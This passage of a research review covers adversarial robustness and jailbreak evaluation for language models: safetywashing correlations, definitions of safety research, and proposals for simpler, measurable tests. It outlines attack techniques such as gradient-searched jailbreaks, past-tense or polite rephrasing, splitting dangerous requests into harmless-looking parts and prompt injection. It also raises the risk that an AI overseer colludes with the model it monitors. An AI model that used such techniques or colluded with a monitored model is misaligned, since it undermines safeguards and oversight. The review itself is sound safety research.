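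Hendrycks's post mentions another objection, that two intelligent agents might collude, but does not answer it. Even a very robust overseer could deliberately let harmful behaviour pass to help the other model. The objection has little force for a simple classifier, which has no plans to pursue with another model, but more capable overseers would need separate safeguards against collusion.

### A measurable test of worst-case behaviour

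Safety often depends on a system's worst behaviour, which is hard to measure. Adversarial robustness is one of the few areas where researchers can define the worst case exactly. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues write it as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), taken over every x′ in C(x).

Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of permitted versions of the input x, and d measures how much the output changes. For a classifier, d can be 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes.

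An attack gives a lower limit on δ*, and a certificate gives an upper limit. The two limits can be close, as they were for the film-review model that Jia and colleagues trained with interval bounds. Claims about a model's honesty or goals seldom come with both an upper and a lower limit.

The changes researchers can measure may not be the ones that matter. A proof of robustness to synonym substitutions does not cover misspellings, and researchers have not agreed on a set C(x) for open-ended prompts. They could spend years improving scores on a convenient problem while deployed systems remain easy to defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 against concentrating too heavily on any one simplification.

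Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, defend simplified problems as a necessary step. They argue that an image classifier that withstands every realistic attack must also withstand tiny changes to pixels, so failure on the small problem implies failure on the large one. They add that researchers who cannot solve carefully defined problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones. The argument is a reasonable guide to research, but it does not strictly hold for chat models, because a model might reliably block dangerous answers even if small changes to a film review still cause errors.

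### Robustness scores and general capability

Robustness research would add little to safety if more capable models became robust anyway. Some people argue that they will, because a superintelligent system would not fall for a trivial change to a picture. Others disagree because attackers also improve, and because greater resistance to poison does not make a person more intelligent. Ren and colleagues called such arguments dubious and tested the question with data.

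They first calculated a capability score for each of the 26 chat models from 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, about 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For the 21 models with enough information, they repeated this with the amount of training computation. A higher robustness score always means that more attacks failed or that the model got more altered texts right.

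| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial NLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks found by gradient search | −28.4% | −9.2% |

Adversarial NLI and AdvGLUE rank models much as an ordinary test of general ability would. The general-ability tests used for comparison had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The original GLUE tasks had a correlation of 61.7% with general ability, so the alterations in AdvGLUE did not make it more distinct from general ability. AdvGLUE++ is a later version of AdvGLUE with attacks designed against chat models.

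Ren and colleagues draw the same conclusion about AdvGLUE++, but the evidence is weaker. Its correlation is well below that of the original tasks, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 72% if the 26 models are treated as independent. Two of the three jailbreak correlations have intervals that include zero, so the jailbreak results are better evidence that capability did not increase robustness than that it reduced it.

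The high correlations are partly due to how researchers built the tests. Adversarial NLI and AdvGLUE contain texts that misled BERT, RoBERTa or similar models, and newer models receive the same texts without being attacked directly. Many Adversarial NLI examples also require outside knowledge, so a more knowledgeable model should do better on them. Hendrycks, who also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had noticed something similar in the earlier forum post. It says that capability barely helps adversarial robustness, but that adversarial texts written by people seem to improve a language model's general ability.

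If scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, a better score could just reflect a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A developer would be doing this if they trained a larger model and reported its higher AdvGLUE score as progress on safety. About half of the safety tests Ren and colleagues examined carry this risk. A high correlation also suggests that scores will keep rising without special effort, which is a reason to work on something else.

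The correlation between capability and robustness does not show that capable models can withstand an attack designed against them. It also does not show how much capability helps, because it uses only the order of the models. If five models, in order of capability, had robustness scores of 60.1%, 60.2%, 60.3%, 60.4% and 60.5%, the correlation would be 100% even though the models were almost equally robust. The cause is uncertain too, because developers may have given the more capable models more safety training.

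A test whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still be useful for comparing defences. If a model's AdvGLUE score rises after researchers add a defence, while its ordinary accuracy stays the same, general capability cannot explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons control for capability, but they doubt that developers will keep to them once a test becomes popular, because developers will want to compare different models too.

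A low correlation with capability does not make a test good, since random scores would also have almost none and would measure nothing. The negative correlations for jailbreaks might also come partly from weak models that complied but gave useless answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. However, the jailbreak prompts in their study were also prepared in advance on other models, so adaptation cannot fully explain the difference in correlations.

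All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Davies later found that capability alone hardly helps against jailbreaks, which is consistent with the low correlations.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

If capability alone does not make models resist jailbreaks, work on their robustness can count as safety research even by a strict standard. Other standards count much more work as safety research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to treating the field as mainly about existential risk. They think this view may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt such risks resist safety measures in general.

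To find out what safety papers are about, researchers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They read the results and kept 383 papers.

| Kind of risk | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Noise and unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 |
| Badly specified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 |
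| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
| Changing conditions | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 |

These numbers add up to 475 because some papers belong to more than one group. Adversarial attacks appear in about 13% of the papers; the review's figure of 10.3% is their share of the 475 labels. The small group on undesirable behaviour includes theoretical papers about a malevolent superintelligence. Most of the other papers deal with problems that systems already have, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe.

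The review is good evidence that a large body of such work exists, but weaker evidence of its share of the field. The reviewers searched for papers on AI that contained a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many on robustness. They reduced this problem by requiring each paper to state a need for safe AI. But they left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people often write about existential risk. They acknowledge these gaps. Their search also predates most of the recent growth in safety papers at the large conferences.

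Their approach would count someone who makes a medical classifier resistant to altered records as a safety researcher, even if that person has never thought about human extinction. Defining the field by its specialised organisations would exclude many such people, since most recent safety papers at the large conferences have no visible link to those organisations.

Ren and colleagues would instead ask whether the work improves safety more than ordinary AI progress would. They complain that papers often count as safety research because a well-known safety team wrote them, because a company wants to look responsible, or because the label helps with grant applications. Their standard would exclude some work that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include. For example, scores on a set of naturally difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image accuracy, so a better score would be weak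 evidence of a distinct gain in safety.

Each definition suits a different purpose. A government looking for people who can test a hospital's AI system would miss many of them if it contacted only organisations concerned with existential risk. A funder seeking to support work that companies would not do anyway would find the standard of Ren and colleagues more useful. For NLP robustness, that standard favours testing models with fresh attacks over raising scores on Adversarial NLI.

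### Harder problems with chat models

The move from classifiers to chat models made robustness more relevant to safety but also harder to study. Rando and colleagues argue that robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

Robustness is harder to define for language models because "harmful" has no formal meaning and attackers may write anything they like. An attack could succeed by asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker supplied, even though the attacker would learn nothing new. Some researchers also allow attackers to retrain the model, which would be pointless in a test of an image classifier because anyone could train it to give wrong answers.

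Finding attacks automatically is harder in text because text consists of separate words, so gradients are a poor guide to which prompt will work. Attack programs therefore often optimise for a substitute goal, such as making the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. In early 2025, people still found stronger jailbreaks than programs did, so defenders could not automatically generate the strongest attacks for training or testing models.

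Evaluation is harder partly because judges make mistakes and companies change their models without notice. Researchers also find it difficult to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. They can check a spam filter's accuracy on ordinary emails, but people use a chat model for many different tasks. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on most jailbreak tests, even though it would be useless.

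Rando and colleagues find similar difficulties in five other areas. One is unlearning, or removing information from a trained model. Unlearning once meant removing the effect of a particular training example, which researchers could check by comparing the result with a model trained without it. With language models, the aim may be to remove dangerous knowledge about biological weapons while keeping ordinary biology, and no exact comparison exists. Prompt injection is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can check whether an agent sent the email the attacker wanted, but the number of possible injections is still unlimited.

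### Repeating old mistakes

Schwinn and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently at about the same time. They worry that research on chat models will repeat the history of image defences, when researchers focused on benchmark scores and most new defences failed once others tested them properly.

They also argue that current tests conflate what a model should refuse with how well it keeps to its rules under attack. For example, some robustness tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. But not all developers train their models to refuse this, and a model may do so without any attack. Its poor score would then reflect the developer's policy, not a lack of robustness.

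Some older checks for faulty robustness tests no longer work for chat models. An attacker who may replace the whole picture can always change an image classifier's answer, so if an attack with no limits fails, something is wrong with the test. Attacks on chat models often have no limits and still fail, so a failed attack doesn't clearly show that the test is faulty.

Schwinn and colleagues therefore want some research to use much simpler goals. They propose testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect more reliably than harmful advice. They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. Researchers would know in advance that a successful prompt exists, so if an attack found none, they could attribute the failure to the attack. They could also check the output for the key without using a language model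 as a judge.

They also recommend public leaderboards, standard software and models that anyone can download, and suggest that companies keep fixed versions of commercial systems available to researchers for a guaranteed period. They think university researchers' limited computing power is better used to produce reliable results than to achieve record success rates against the newest commercial model.

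One of their predictions has not held up well. They expected few independent re-tests of defences for language models, because such tests are expensive and need a lot of human work, but Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve later in 2025. That group had ample computing power, however, so most university researchers might not be able to do the same.

### Arguments against the two critiques

Both papers discuss the objection that simple problems are too far from reality. Real chat services combine a model with filters, account monitoring and other safeguards, and a test of the model alone may miss how these parts interact. Schwinn and colleagues also mention that people discovered they could defeat many models by putting a harmful request in the past tense or making it polite, which automatic attacks on simplified problems had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues answer that their proposal is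 meant to add to realistic tests, not replace them.

Rando and colleagues consider the view that jailbreaks are an easier problem than adversarial images. An image classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and not in others, but a chat model should never explain how to build a bomb. A defence might therefore look for signs of the forbidden content inside the model or in its answer, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, and that similar ways of detecting altered images eventually failed.

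Schwinn and colleagues are more hopeful on this point. A picture classifier outputs only a label, which reveals little about an attack, but a chat model's answer can show that something has gone wrong. They note that filters on prompts and answers have performed well in tests. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of safeguards protect users but worry that secret and complicated systems are hard for outsiders to examine.

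Some researchers believe the field is already making progress. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models may resist typical attacks better while their worst-case behaviour has hardly improved. Later evidence partly supports the optimistic view. Expert testers at AISI and FAR.AI found some recent models much harder to jailbreak than others, though AISI found that the improvement did not extend to all kinds of harmful request.

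Automatic attacks have also improved since Rando and colleagues described them as weaker than human attacks. AISI's automated jailbreak technique makes strong tests more practical for those with access to it, though *AgentDyn* suggests that other researchers still struggle to find strong attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues also discuss the objection that AI is advancing too quickly for small problems to be worth solving. A method developed on a small public model may be obsolete by the time other researchers have checked it, or a company may already have discovered it. The results of Ren and colleagues suggest a related risk. More capable models may soon do well on a simple test made of fixed public texts for reasons unrelated to robustness, as seems to have happened with AdvGLUE. Running a new attack against each model would reduce this risk, but it would take more resources and make scores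 harder to compare.

The call for simpler tests also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' 2022 complaint that text attacks were not realistic enough. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. A paper about abusive comments getting past a working filter needs a realistic attacker, even if "abusive" has no exact definition. A paper that compares search methods needs a goal that everyone can check, so it can use a hidden key, but its success rate should not be presented as the risk to a deployed chat model.
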